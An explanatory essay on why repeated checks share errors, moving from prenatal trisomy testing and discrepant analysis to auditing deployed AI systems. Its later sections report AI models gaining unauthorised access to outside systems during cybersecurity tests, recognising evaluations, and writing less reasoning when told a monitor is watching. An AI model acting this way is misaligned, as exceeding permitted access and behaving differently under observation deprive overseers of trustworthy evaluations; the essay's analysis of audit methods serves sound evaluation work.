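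Suppose that 1% of fetuses have a trisomy, and that a test has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. One positive raises the odds of a trisomy from 1:99 to 10:1, a probability of 90.9%. A second positive from an equally accurate, conditionally independent test multiplies the odds by 990 again, to 9,900:1, a probability of 99.99%.

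Now suppose that 80% of the first test's false positives recur in the second test. Among unaffected women who have already had one positive, the chance of another is then 80% instead of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of the second positive is only 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24, so the odds rise from 10:1 to 12.4:1 and the probability from 90.9% to 92.5%.

In the same calculation for 100,000 women, 1,000 have an affected fetus and 99,000 do not. The first test is positive for 990 of the affected pregnancies and 99 of the unaffected ones. An independent second test is positive for about 980 of those 990 affected pregnancies and almost certainly none of the 99 unaffected ones. If instead 80% of false positives recur, about 79 unaffected pregnancies test positive twice.

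| Share of false positives that recur | Chance that the fetus is affected after two positives |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% (conditionally independent) | 99.99% |
| 10% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 95.2% |
| 80% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 90.8% |

The last figure is slightly below the 90.9% after one test because the second test repeats every false positive and misses a few affected pregnancies. In this example, the probability that a pregnancy is affected after two positives reaches 99% only if no more than one in ten false positives recurs.

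More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose that the 79 recurring errors are all trisomies confined to the trophoblast, and that the trophoblast is trisomic in every affected pregnancy. Even a perfect test of the trophoblast would be positive for 1,000 affected and 79 unaffected pregnancies, so the probability that the fetus is affected could never exceed 92.7%. Two positives would make it almost certain that the trophoblast is trisomic, but would leave much more doubt about the fetus.

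A test with a different source of error could change the probability substantially. If a woman with two correlated positives had a third test that was equally accurate but independent of both, another positive would raise the probability from 92.5% to 99.99%, while a normal result would lower it to about 11%.

### How often do false positives recur in practice?

The 80% is invented, and the real share seems to vary a lot between chromosomes. The most useful data come from *Assessment of Placental Chromosomal Mosaicism during Prenatal Cell-Free DNA Screening* (Flowers, Love and colleagues, 2025), a Melbourne study of 76,329 cell-free DNA tests. Software estimated what fraction of the placental DNA was trisomic. The team classified a positive result as mosaic if this fraction was below 0.7, and left results unclassified if the sample contained too little placental DNA. For 21 of the mosaic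 results, a laboratory also tested the villi.

| Trisomy | Non-mosaic positives that were correct | Mosaic positives that were correct | Mosaic positives found again in the villi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 99.3% | 50% | 7 of 10 |
| 18 | 97.6% | 22.7% | 1 of 7 |
| 13 | 93.9% | 0% | 4 of 4 |

Trisomy 13 is the clearest example of shared error. The villi contained the trisomy in all four pregnancies tested, but none of the mosaic trisomy 13 results in the study proved correct for the fetus. A doctor who counted the villus result as independent confirmation would have been wrong each time. For trisomy 18, at most one in seven false positives recurred. The trisomy 21 figure is harder to interpret, because half of the mosaic results were correct and should have recurred. These numbers are very small and leave out false positives that looked non-mosaic.

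A false positive may not recur because abnormal cells are often patchy. The whole trophoblast probably releases DNA into the mother's blood, whereas a biopsy removes only a little tissue from one area. *Confined Placental Mosaicism Detected With Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* (Eggenhuizen, Go and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 88 placentas after birth. When the abnormality was only in the trophoblast (type I), 72% of trophoblast biopsies contained no abnormal cells. When it was in both layers (type III), 47% contained none.

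In *Noninvasive prenatal testing as compared to chorionic villus sampling is more sensitive*, Van Opstal, Eggenhuizen and colleagues in Rotterdam describe four women whose cell-free DNA tests were positive for a rare trisomy (one test was positive for two). CVS found normal chromosomes in both layers of the villi each time. After delivery, the team took four biopsies from each placenta and found the trisomy in all four placentas. In one placenta, it appeared in a single biopsy and in only 10% of the trophoblast cells there. So CVS had missed abnormal placental cells that the blood test correctly detected.

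Three of the babies were healthy. The fourth pregnancy ended at 20 weeks after the membranes ruptured, and the team could not obtain cord blood to rule out trisomy 8 in the fetus. A normal biopsy after a positive blood test is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that the positive result was a technical error.

These findings allow a rough estimate of what a rapid CVS result adds after a positive blood test for trisomy 18. Flowers and colleagues found that 81% of all positives for trisomy 18 were correct. The Irish Times, reporting on the Dublin case in 2019, put the placental test's false-positive rate at about 0.15%. If that rate applied to women who already had a positive blood test, and the placental test's sensitivity was 99%, a positive rapid result would raise the probability of trisomy 18 from 81% to 99.96%.

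But 0.15% is the rate for women in general, and women with a positive blood test are much more likely to have a trisomy confined to the trophoblast. If one in seven false positives recurs, the probability rises only to 97%, and if 80% recur, it rises to 84%. The probability would be lower still for a woman with two normal scans. On the Melbourne evidence, the higher recurrence rate is more plausible for trisomy 18. The Dublin doctors were therefore right to see the rapid result as substantial evidence, but they should not have treated it as conclusive.

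### Three kinds of repetition

Doctors can repeat a test by rereading the same sample, resampling the same tissue or sampling a different tissue. These can expose different errors.

| Repetition | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it may repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rereading the same sample | Running the same blood sample again | Measurement noise, a failed run | A mislabelled tube, an unrepresentative biopsy, a trisomy confined to the placenta |
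| Resampling the same tissue | Taking a second placental biopsy | A mislabelled tube, an unrepresentative biopsy | A trisomy confined to the placenta |
| Sampling a different tissue | Amniocentesis after CVS | A trisomy confined to the placenta | A failure to detect abnormal cells that are in neither tissue |

Rereading the same blood sample can spare women a false alarm without another needle. The Melbourne laboratory suspected that another 63 positive results were false, because the statistics were borderline or the samples seemed poor, so it retested them. Of these, 53 came back as low risk, 3 as high risk, and 7 gave no result. But if the trophoblast has a trisomy, rereading the sample will tend to confirm it, even if the fetus is normal.

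A Danish study illustrates the limits of resampling. For *Mosaicism for copy number variations in the placenta is even more difficult* (2021), Lund, Becher and colleagues collected the placentas from 15 pregnancies in which CVS had found mosaicism. They took five samples from each placenta, one from the middle and four from set positions around it, and analysed them with microarrays. In ten of the pregnancies, CVS had found an extra or missing whole chromosome, and five of those placentas still had it. In the other five, CVS had found a missing or duplicated part of a chromosome, and four of those placentas had the same change or a related one nearby.

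The original finding, or something close to it, reappeared in nine of the 15 placentas, but only two of the 15 babies were affected. So in at least seven pregnancies, further samples supported the placental finding although the baby did not have the abnormality. Taking 50 samples from each placenta would have given a better map of the placenta, but the placenta could still have had an abnormality that the baby did not.

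Extra samples sometimes made the results harder to interpret. In one pregnancy, CVS found a small duplication on chromosome 9. None of the five later samples contained that exact duplication, and each had a different set of changes on the same chromosome. In another, CVS found mosaic trisomy 7. The trisomy was absent from all five later samples, but one had changes on three other chromosomes. Amniocentesis was normal in both pregnancies. In such cases, Lund and colleagues advise doctors to discuss amniocentesis and ultrasound with parents and not to focus on the particular change CVS found.

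The amount of mosaicism helped predict what resampling the placenta would find. When at least 30% of the cells in the CVS sample were abnormal, the finding reappeared in all seven placentas, compared with two of eight when the share was lower. The study is too small to show whether the amount of mosaicism also helps predict the state of the fetus.

A second test can sometimes use a different tissue without a new procedure. In the Dublin case, the culture used the same biopsy as the rapid result but grew cells from the core of the villi, so it could expose an error that came from the trophoblast. It could not have exposed a mislabelled biopsy, because both tests would have used the wrong woman's tissue. A culture of the core also cannot rule out a trisomy that is in both placental layers but not in the fetus. Amniocentesis can help with both problems, but it requires a second needle and a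 longer wait.

Using a different machine on the same tissue is a weaker check. If a microarray confirms a rapid test on DNA from whole villi, the rapid test probably measured the sample correctly, but the sample may still misrepresent the fetus. A laboratory can learn something new by repeating the same rapid test on cultured cells, because the cells are different. English laboratories may do this, according to PHE Screening's *New ‘all-in-one’ FASP handbook published* (2021).

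Under the same English guidance, whether a further check is needed depends on the pattern of the rapid result. The rapid test measures short stretches of DNA whose length varies from person to person. If the three copies of a chromosome show three different lengths, the trisomy was present at conception, and PHE Screening treats the result as true of the baby. If they show only two lengths, the extra copy may have arisen later and be confined to the placenta. The laboratory then tests the sample further, which PHE Screening expects to happen with fewer than 0.5% of CVS samples.

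The first half of that rule is sound, but the second half is less secure. Three lengths show that the pregnancy began with an extra chromosome, which the fetus may since have lost through trisomy rescue. They make a true fetal trisomy more likely, but they are still evidence from the placenta. If the scan is normal, there is still a good argument for waiting for the culture.

### CVS or amniocentesis after a positive blood test?

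Specialists disagree about whether CVS or amniocentesis should follow a positive cell-free DNA test. The main argument for CVS is that it can be done several weeks earlier, which gives the woman more time to decide what to do if the fetus does have a trisomy.

The argument is strongest when the laboratory examines the trophoblast and the core separately. Supporters of CVS accept the core as a good guide to the fetus if it is entirely normal or entirely trisomic, and recommend amniocentesis only if it is mosaic. Van Opstal and colleagues predict that 2% of women would need amniocentesis after CVS for trisomy 21, 4% for trisomy 18, and between 8% and 22% for trisomy 13. The range for trisomy 13 is wide partly because some specialists also want amniocentesis when the trisomy is in the trophoblast and the core is normal.

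If 1,000 women choose CVS after a positive test for trisomy 21, about 980 avoid both the wait and a second procedure. After a positive test for trisomy 13, as many as 220 in 1,000 would need both procedures.

CVS can also explain a false alarm. If the trophoblast is trisomic and the core is normal, the abnormal DNA probably came from the trophoblast. If both layers are affected but the fetus turns out to be normal, doctors know to watch its growth more closely. A normal amniocentesis result cannot distinguish these situations from each other or from a technical error. Eggenhuizen and colleagues note that most follow-up of positive blood tests now uses amniotic fluid, so doctors often don't learn which type of placental mosaicism a woman has.

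The argument for amniocentesis is that it avoids placental tissue. A literature review, *Diagnostic testing after positive results on cell free DNA screening* (2021), recommends considering amniocentesis when the blood test suggests trisomy 13, monosomy X or a rare trisomy and the early scan is normal. Confined placental mosaicism is common with these abnormalities. In the Melbourne study, 55% of positive results for trisomy 13 were correct, compared with 93% for trisomy 21.

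The two sides differ most over the rare trisomies. Van Opstal and colleagues recommend CVS for trisomies 3, 7, 8, 9 and 20, which usually affect only the trophoblast, and amniocentesis for the other rare ones. The 2021 review instead suggests starting with CVS for chromosomes 6, 7, 11, 14, 15 and 20, because of the risk from uniparental disomy, and following an abnormal result with amniocentesis. The recommendations agree on chromosomes 7 and 20 but conflict on several others, such as 8 and 15.

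Both biopsy and amniocentesis can miss trisomy 8. A biopsy can miss a patchy trisomy, as it did in three of the four Rotterdam pregnancies. Amniocentesis can miss trisomy 8 even when the fetus has it, so it may be nearly independent of the placental tests and still not be sensitive enough. A normal result from either procedure doesn't rule out trisomy 8, and a detailed scan is worth having whichever one the woman chooses.

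For trisomies 18 and 21, CVS seems a reasonable choice if the laboratory tests the two layers of the villi separately and the woman can wait for the result from the core. For trisomy 13 with a normal scan, amniocentesis seems the better choice, unless the woman values an early answer enough to accept a substantial chance of needing a second procedure. If the laboratory offers only a rapid test on whole villi, the case for CVS is much weaker for all three trisomies, because that test relies largely on the same tissue that produced the first positive result.

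## What goes wrong when only discordant results are tested again?

Doctors usually order a second test only when the first result looks odd, either because the cells are mixed or because the result conflicts with the scan. The same rule would appeal to an auditor with a small budget, who could spend all of it on surprising findings. The most obvious problem with this selective retesting is that errors that look ordinary are never rechecked.

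### Errors that look normal

Döttelmayer and Fauth report one such error, a trisomy 21 found in fetal skin but not in the villi. The placental result was not mosaic and was the same in both layers, so a rule that called for amniocentesis only after a mosaic result would have missed this pregnancy. The trisomy probably came from a division error in cells of the embryo itself, so even more careful analysis of the villi would not have found it.

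The only warning was the thickened fluid layer on the scan. A wider rule that also counted a conflict with the scan as discordance would have led to amniocentesis, which would have had a good chance of finding the trisomy because amniotic fluid contains cells from the fetal skin. But neither rule would have led to a second test for a fetus with the same chromosomes and a normal scan.

A complete mismatch of this kind is very rare if the laboratory reads both layers of the villi. Most published cases come from laboratories that used only short-term culture. Grati estimates that a laboratory misses a fetal abnormality in about 1 in 1,000 samples if it reads only the trophoblast, and in about 1 in 2,200 if it reads only the mesenchyme. In those pregnancies the layer being read looks normal, so the laboratory could follow up every discordant result perfectly and still miss all of the affected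 fetuses.

Laboratories solved most of this problem by reading both layers of every sample, whatever the first reading showed. This brings the rate of missed abnormalities below 1 in 40,000 without another needle procedure.

Offering amniocentesis to everyone would be a bad way to find the remaining errors. Among a million women with normal results from both layers, at most about 25 would have an affected fetus. If amniocentesis causes one to three miscarriages per thousand procedures, testing all of these women would cause 1,000 to 3,000 miscarriages. Doctors are therefore right to reserve it for suspicious results, but they can defend that policy only because they have an estimate of how rare the remaining errors are. An auditor who has never checked a system's unremarkable outputs lacks such an estimate, and so can't defend retesting only the suspicious ones in the same way.

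### How discrepant analysis flatters a test

Selective retesting also distorts estimates of how accurate a test is. Researchers who evaluate a new medical test often have no perfect test to compare it with, so they use an existing, imperfect one. When the two disagree, they may run a third test, the resolver, and revise the results to match it. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Alula Hadgu criticized it in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996), as did William Miller in *Bias in discrepant analysis* (1998). *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

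The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical tests, also advises against it. A worked example in FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) involves 220 people who have both a new test and an imperfect comparison test. The two tests disagree about nine people, and the researchers give only those nine a third test, which is always right. They then change the comparison result wherever the third test contradicts it:

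| | Comparison test positive | Comparison test negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New test positive | 40, revised to 45 | 5, revised to 0 |
| New test negative | 4, revised to 1 | 171, revised to 174 |

Before the revision, the tests agreed on 211 of the 220 people, or 95.9%. Afterwards they seem to agree on 219, or 99.5%. If the researchers treat the revised columns as the truth, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 affected people, a sensitivity of 98%.

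In the example, the new test detects 44 of the 51 people who have the condition, so its real sensitivity is 86%. Six of the seven people it misses are among the 171 who tested negative on both tests. Because the tests agreed, nobody checked those six, and the revised table counts them as healthy. One of the 40 people who tested positive on both tests is actually healthy.

The third test in this example is perfect, so the problem comes entirely from the choice of whom to retest. The revision can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse, so agreement can't fall. FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would improve agreement. With nine coin tosses, the tests would on average seem to agree about 98% of people.

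Retesting the disagreements can show which test is right more often. In the example, that is the new test, because the third test agrees with it eight times out of nine. But to estimate the new test's accuracy, researchers must also check at least some of the people whose two results agreed, using a test they can treat as the truth.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, handles the problem well. The researchers retested 86 discordant results with a third test, which matched the new system in 55 cases and the comparison test in 31. They published those counts but left the original results unchanged, because the third test could also be wrong and they had used it only on disagreements.

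Verification bias, a more general form of the same problem, arises when a test result influences who gets the definitive check. Suppose that 1,000 people have a disease and a screening test detects 800 of them. Doctors confirm all 800 cases with a biopsy, but only 20 of the 200 people the test missed ever have one. The test then appears to have detected 800 of 820 known cases, a sensitivity of 98%, when its real sensitivity is 80%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a 2010 analysis of screening trials that use two tests in a row, found that the size of the bias depends partly on how often both tests miss the same case. Placental data have a similar gap, because the 12.8% confirmation rate comes from women with mosaic results, so we can't use it to estimate how often an ordinary CVS result is wrong.

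### Testing until the answer suits

Selective retesting can also give the tester some control over the answer. Before a drug maker sells a batch of tablets, it tests a sample, for example to check that the tablets contain the right amount of the active ingredient. When a test failed, some companies tested again and released the batch once they had a pass. They had no reason to repeat a test that passed the first time. The industry calls this "testing into compliance".

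In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), the government asked a federal court in New Jersey to restrain a generic drug maker that had, among other failings, released batches in this way. Judge Alfred Wolin held that a company must investigate a failing result and can't dismiss it just because later tests pass. If the investigation finds a laboratory mistake, such as a wrongly diluted sample, the company may discard the result and repeat the test. Otherwise the failure still counts as evidence about the batch. Wolin didn't set a maximum number of retests, but held that they could not go on indefinitely. He also held that a company could not use a new sample to clear a failed batch unless it had evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative or badly prepared.

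The FDA turned these principles into a procedure in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, which it revised in 2022. The laboratory first looks for a cause by checking the instruments, calculations and solutions the analyst used. If it then retests, it follows a written limit on the number of retests and may not change that limit after seeing the results. If it finds no laboratory error, it must report the original failure along with the retests and consider all of them when deciding whether to release the batch.

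The guidance also warns companies against averaging a failing result with passing ones. Suppose tablets must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose, and three measurements give 86%, 93% and 94%. The average is 91%, which would pass. But if the 86% is accurate, some patients will get too little of the drug, and the average hides this.

The same thing can happen in an AI audit, even if the auditor draws every sample honestly and independently. Suppose a customer-service chatbot gives wrong refund advice in 2% of conversations. It passes the audit if a random sample of 200 conversations contains no more than two errors (1%), so it has a 24% chance of passing. If the company may order up to three more samples after a failure and stop at the first pass, the chance rises to 66%. If the auditor instead always drew all four samples and applied the same 1% limit to the 800 conversations together,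 the chatbot would pass only about 2% of the time.

Banning second samples would be unfair to good systems. A chatbot with an error rate of 0.5% would fail the first audit about 8% of the time by chance, and a second sample could show that the failure was bad luck. The auditor needs to decide beforehand how many samples to draw and how to combine them (the stopping rule), and must count the first sample unless a documented reason exists to discard it.

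Wolin objected to using a new sample to replace a genuine failure, so his objection does not count against confirmatory audits in general. A company that has tested one bad tablet and ten good ones has learned that the batch is uneven. Similarly, if a chatbot fails on Monday's conversations and passes on Tuesday's, the auditor should find out what differed between the two days before concluding that Monday's result was a fluke.

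### Unremarkable results in AI audits

The enforcement of New York City's law on hiring algorithms offers a good example of errors behind ordinary-looking results. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias, and must publish a summary of the findings. A city department enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

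If the state auditors had rechecked only the case that the city had flagged, they would have missed nearly all of the 17 potential violations. These cases were not confirmed violations, and a disagreement between two reviewers does not prove which of them was right. The review also covered whether employers followed the law, not how well their hiring tools worked. But the gap between the two reviews is so large that the city's finding of almost no violations was clearly weak evidence of compliance.

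*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), a study of how errors in AI labels affect research, gives a larger and more detailed example. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The usual way to check such labels is to read a sample of the postings that the model flagged as remote. That check would have found few errors, since about 95% of the flagged postings were remote according to their text.

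But the model also missed 2,637 of the 4,787 postings that employers had marked as remote, or 55%. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once further down. Long postings were often for better-paid jobs, so a researcher who relied on the labels would have estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs, when the corrected figure was about 15%.

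Farahat also tested which kind of error distorted the estimated pay gap, treating the employers' own records as the truth. Removing every false positive changed the estimate from 9.0% to 8.0%, slightly further from the true value of 16.2%. Removing every false negative instead changed it to 16.5%. Labelling more postings would not have helped, because the model would have kept making the same kinds of errors.

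Checking only the model's apparent false positives would have made it look even better. It had flagged about 300 postings for which employers had not ticked the "remote" box, but the text of 86% of them said the job was remote. An auditor who read only those postings would have concluded that the model was more reliable than the employers' records, and would not have seen any of the remote jobs the model missed.

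The 55% figure overstates how often the model misread postings. Only about 27% of the postings it missed stated that the job was remote, and about half didn't indicate either way. Many of those gave their location only as "United States", which almost always meant a remote job, but the model had only the title and description. The pay estimate was still too low, whatever the reason for the misses.

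In Farahat's audit, readers who could not see the salaries first checked a pilot sample of 350 flagged and unflagged postings. They found 62 misses and 8 false positives. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, Farahat estimated that misses caused 91% of the error in the pay gap, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. The second wave of reading therefore needed to cover the unflagged postings, which the usual check would have skipped.

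This won't be true of every set of labels. Farahat's calculations suggest that if remote jobs are rare and the model's errors are random, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives, and the second wave should concentrate on flagged postings. The auditor can find out which situation applies only by reading some flagged and some unflagged postings.

### Checking a random share of the rest

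The obvious reply to these objections is to retest every discordant result and also a random share of the unremarkable ones. In the FDA example, the researchers could give the third test to all nine people with discordant results and to a random half of the other 211. They would expect to find about three of the six hidden misses. Since each person in that half stands for two, they would then estimate six hidden misses and a sensitivity of about 86% instead of 98%.

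This repair would require about 115 extra tests instead of nine, and the estimate would be imprecise because chance would affect how many of the six misses the researchers found. If they found only one, they would estimate a sensitivity of about 94%, and if they found five, about 80%. Even so, all of these estimates are closer to the truth than the one from discrepant analysis.

Rarer errors take more checks to find. If 1 in 1,000 unremarkable results is wrong, an auditor must recheck about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. At two minutes per chatbot conversation, that would take 100 hours. Farahat faced the same difficulty with the job postings, where a random sample of 250 would have contained only about 18 misses. An auditor can do better by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, provided that every result has some known chance of selection.

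Testing an AI system again mostly takes money and time. Rereading a stored conversation does not harm the customer, whereas amniocentesis can end a healthy pregnancy. The best medical reason for not retesting unremarkable results therefore does not apply to most AI audits, though privacy rules may limit which conversations an auditor can read.

Random rechecks also make it harder for an auditor to keep testing until the answer suits them. If the auditor chooses the sample before seeing the results, they are as likely to recheck good results as bad ones, and corrections can go in both directions. This works only if the auditor reports every recheck. Random rechecks also can't correct an error that both checks share. If a chatbot gives advice based on an outdated refund policy and the reviewers use the same policy, they will approve the wrong answers however many they read.

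Auditors should also weight the random rechecks before pooling them with the discordant ones. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 look suspicious. The auditor rechecks all 100 and finds 50 errors, then rechecks a random 100 of the other 9,900 and finds 2. Pooling without weights gives 52 errors in 200 outputs, or 26%. But the auditor rechecked only 1 in 99 of the outputs that looked fine, so each error found there represents about 99. The correct estimate is therefore 248 errors in 10,000, or about 2.5%, and about 198 of those errors are among the outputs that looked fine.

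## In what ways can a check on a deployed AI system misrepresent the system?

An auditor who samples and weights outputs correctly can still get a misleading first result. The check may be too small, or it may cover only one part of a system whose parts behave differently. The system may also change after the check, or the model may detect the test and behave differently because of it. Placental testing has close parallels to the problems of small samples and uneven parts, a weak parallel to change over time, and no parallel to a model that reacts to the test.

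### Chance

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Standard safety benchmarks rarely reveal this because they typically test each prompt (the text sent to the model) only one to three times, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026).

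Broadwater gave several models about 90 prompts based on a safety benchmark. With three tries per prompt, some models looked about equally safe, but with many more tries their failure rates differed substantially. Only the longer test included settings that make answers more random, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference.

The arithmetic is the same as for abnormal cells in amniotic fluid. If a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in three tries is 0.95³, or 86%. In 50 tries it is 8%.

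Repeating the same prompts can't make up for having too few of them. Suppose a customer-service chatbot always gives wrong advice on 2% of the questions that customers ask. A random sample of 50 questions has a 36% chance of containing none of those questions, and the auditor would then find nothing wrong even after asking each one a hundred times.

A sound system can also fail a check by chance, and the more systems an auditor checks, the more likely it is that at least one sound system will fail. Suppose 20 chatbots each give wrong advice in 1% of conversations, and the auditor samples 50 conversations from each. There is an 85% chance that at least one sample will show an error rate of 4% or more.

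*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how much of a result that looks publishable can be due to chance. Sarkar asked eight models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, giving each model the same prompt between two and five times. Each pair of lists was scored by dividing the number of items they shared by the number of distinct items across both, so matching lists scored 1. The average scores produced a neat ranking, from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent.

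Sarkar then tested the ranking by randomly resampling the original prompts thousands of times and ranking the models again each time. The bottom model stayed last in 99% of these trials. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The model in first place had results for only three prompts. A newer version of it scored much lower, at 0.70, but the two versions shared only two prompts, and both scored a perfect 1 on those.

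Of seven claims and assumptions that Sarkar re-examined, only the one about the worst model held up. Not all of the others failed because of chance. For example, Sarkar had concluded that a DeepSeek model could not do the task at all, but the most likely explanation is that Sarkar's software timed out before the model answered. A larger sample would not have corrected that mistake.

A small check can be enough for an auditor to identify a very bad system, because a large difference is unlikely to arise by chance. It is much less useful for deciding which of two fairly good systems is better, or whether an error rate is just above or below a limit.

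Chance can mislead an auditor who samples too few answers, much as it can mislead a technician who counts too few placental cells. Just as the technician can count more cells, the auditor can draw more prompts and more answers.

### Parts that differ

Users of a deployed AI system may reach different servers, safety filters or even models under the same name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), another model answers the requests those safeguards block. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. An auditor who tested Fable only with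 such requests would mostly be measuring the other two models.

Those differences are deliberate, but in August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers created unintended ones that the company did not understand for weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses.

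The routing fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

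The risk varied between users because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The share of misdirected requests also depended on which company hosted the model. It peaked at 0.18% for customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% for those who used Google's. An auditor testing through Google would have needed about 250,000 requests to expect even one to be misdirected, and could have truthfully reported that the routing worked well while many of Anthropic's direct customers were getting worse answers.

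Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a fault in one step may not spoil the final answer. The early complaints also looked like normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made it harder to see what was wrong.

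An average can hide a fault of this kind. On 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected, so a random sample of 200 would have had a 20% chance of containing none of them. Even a sample that did contain some might not have revealed the fault, because a request that reaches the wrong server can still get a good answer. If the normal error rate was 5% and the wrong servers doubled it to 10%, the overall rate would have risen only to 5.04%. In the worst hour it would have reached 5.8%, which a sample of 200 could not reliably distinguish from 5%.

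The averages also made the problem sound less serious. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's notice from early September, according to which the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests over almost a month. That was fair for the month as a whole, but not for the worst hour or for a programmer whose whole conversation was going to the wrong server.

Differences between kinds of input can be just as large. Sarkar's original prompts were written for the study and had labels marking many of the rules. In a later test with 19 real prompts without such labels, the average agreement between repeated lists was only 0.22. The two tests used mostly different models, so the difference can't all be attributed to the labels. Still, anyone who used the original scores to predict performance on real prompts would probably have been far too optimistic. Results can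 differ in the same way across languages and user groups, and an auditor who tests only in English has no evidence about how a chatbot answers in Spanish.

Sometimes a check leaves out part of a system's activity, and a larger sample of the rest won't reveal problems in the part left out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search, done with help from an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that should have been included, and that set contained a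 fourth incident.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that the original list was nearly complete, although Claude may share some blind spots with the related models whose transcripts it reviewed. The problem was highly concentrated, since all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

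A service with both good and faulty servers is the closest counterpart to mosaicism, in which one placenta contains both normal and trisomic cells. Consecutive messages in a conversation tend to go to the same server, so an auditor who sends 200 messages in one conversation may test only one server and miss faults on the others, much as a single biopsy can miss a patchy trisomy.

### Changes between two checks

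In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three unrelated changes to Claude Code that reduced its quality for some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different problems depending on when they used the tool and what they used it for. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April.

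The underlying model had not changed. The three changes were in the software around it, and one of them concerned how much the model reasoned before answering. An auditor who checked Claude Code in February and again in early April could therefore have got two conflicting results that were both right at the time. If the auditor had recorded only the model's name, they might have concluded that one of the results must be wrong.

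An upgrade can also change which parts of a service users reach. Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. If an auditor repeated cybersecurity prompts after the upgrade and got different answers, the cause might be a better model or a filter that let more prompts through.

Sometimes the auditor can't repeat the check. Sarkar tested open models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. The researcher could still re-analyse the saved answers but couldn't collect new ones from those four. Nobody can now establish why the DeepSeek model failed, because it is no longer available either.

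Change over time is easy to confuse with a difference between parts of a system. Among customers who used Sonnet 4 directly, being sent to the wrong server was twenty times as common on 31 August 2025 as on 5 August. But to an auditor who tested direct access on 5 August and access through Google on 31 August, the problem would have appeared to shrink.

A check can misrepresent a deployed AI system if the system has changed since the check was done. Three weeks is long enough for a company to replace the model, its instructions and the tools it can use, so when two checks conflict, an auditor must first ask whether both were of the same system. Doctors rarely have this problem when a placental biopsy at 12 weeks conflicts with amniocentesis at 15, because the fetus does not usually acquire or lose a trisomy between the tests. They can therefore look for an explanation in the tissue or the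 laboratory.

### Models that react to the test

Developers and outside evaluators often test AI models in artificial situations, for example by giving a model a chance to cheat and seeing whether it does. Many recent models can recognise such tests. If a model behaves better in them than with real users, the check will make it look safer than it is.

In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning after OpenAI told them a monitor was watching.

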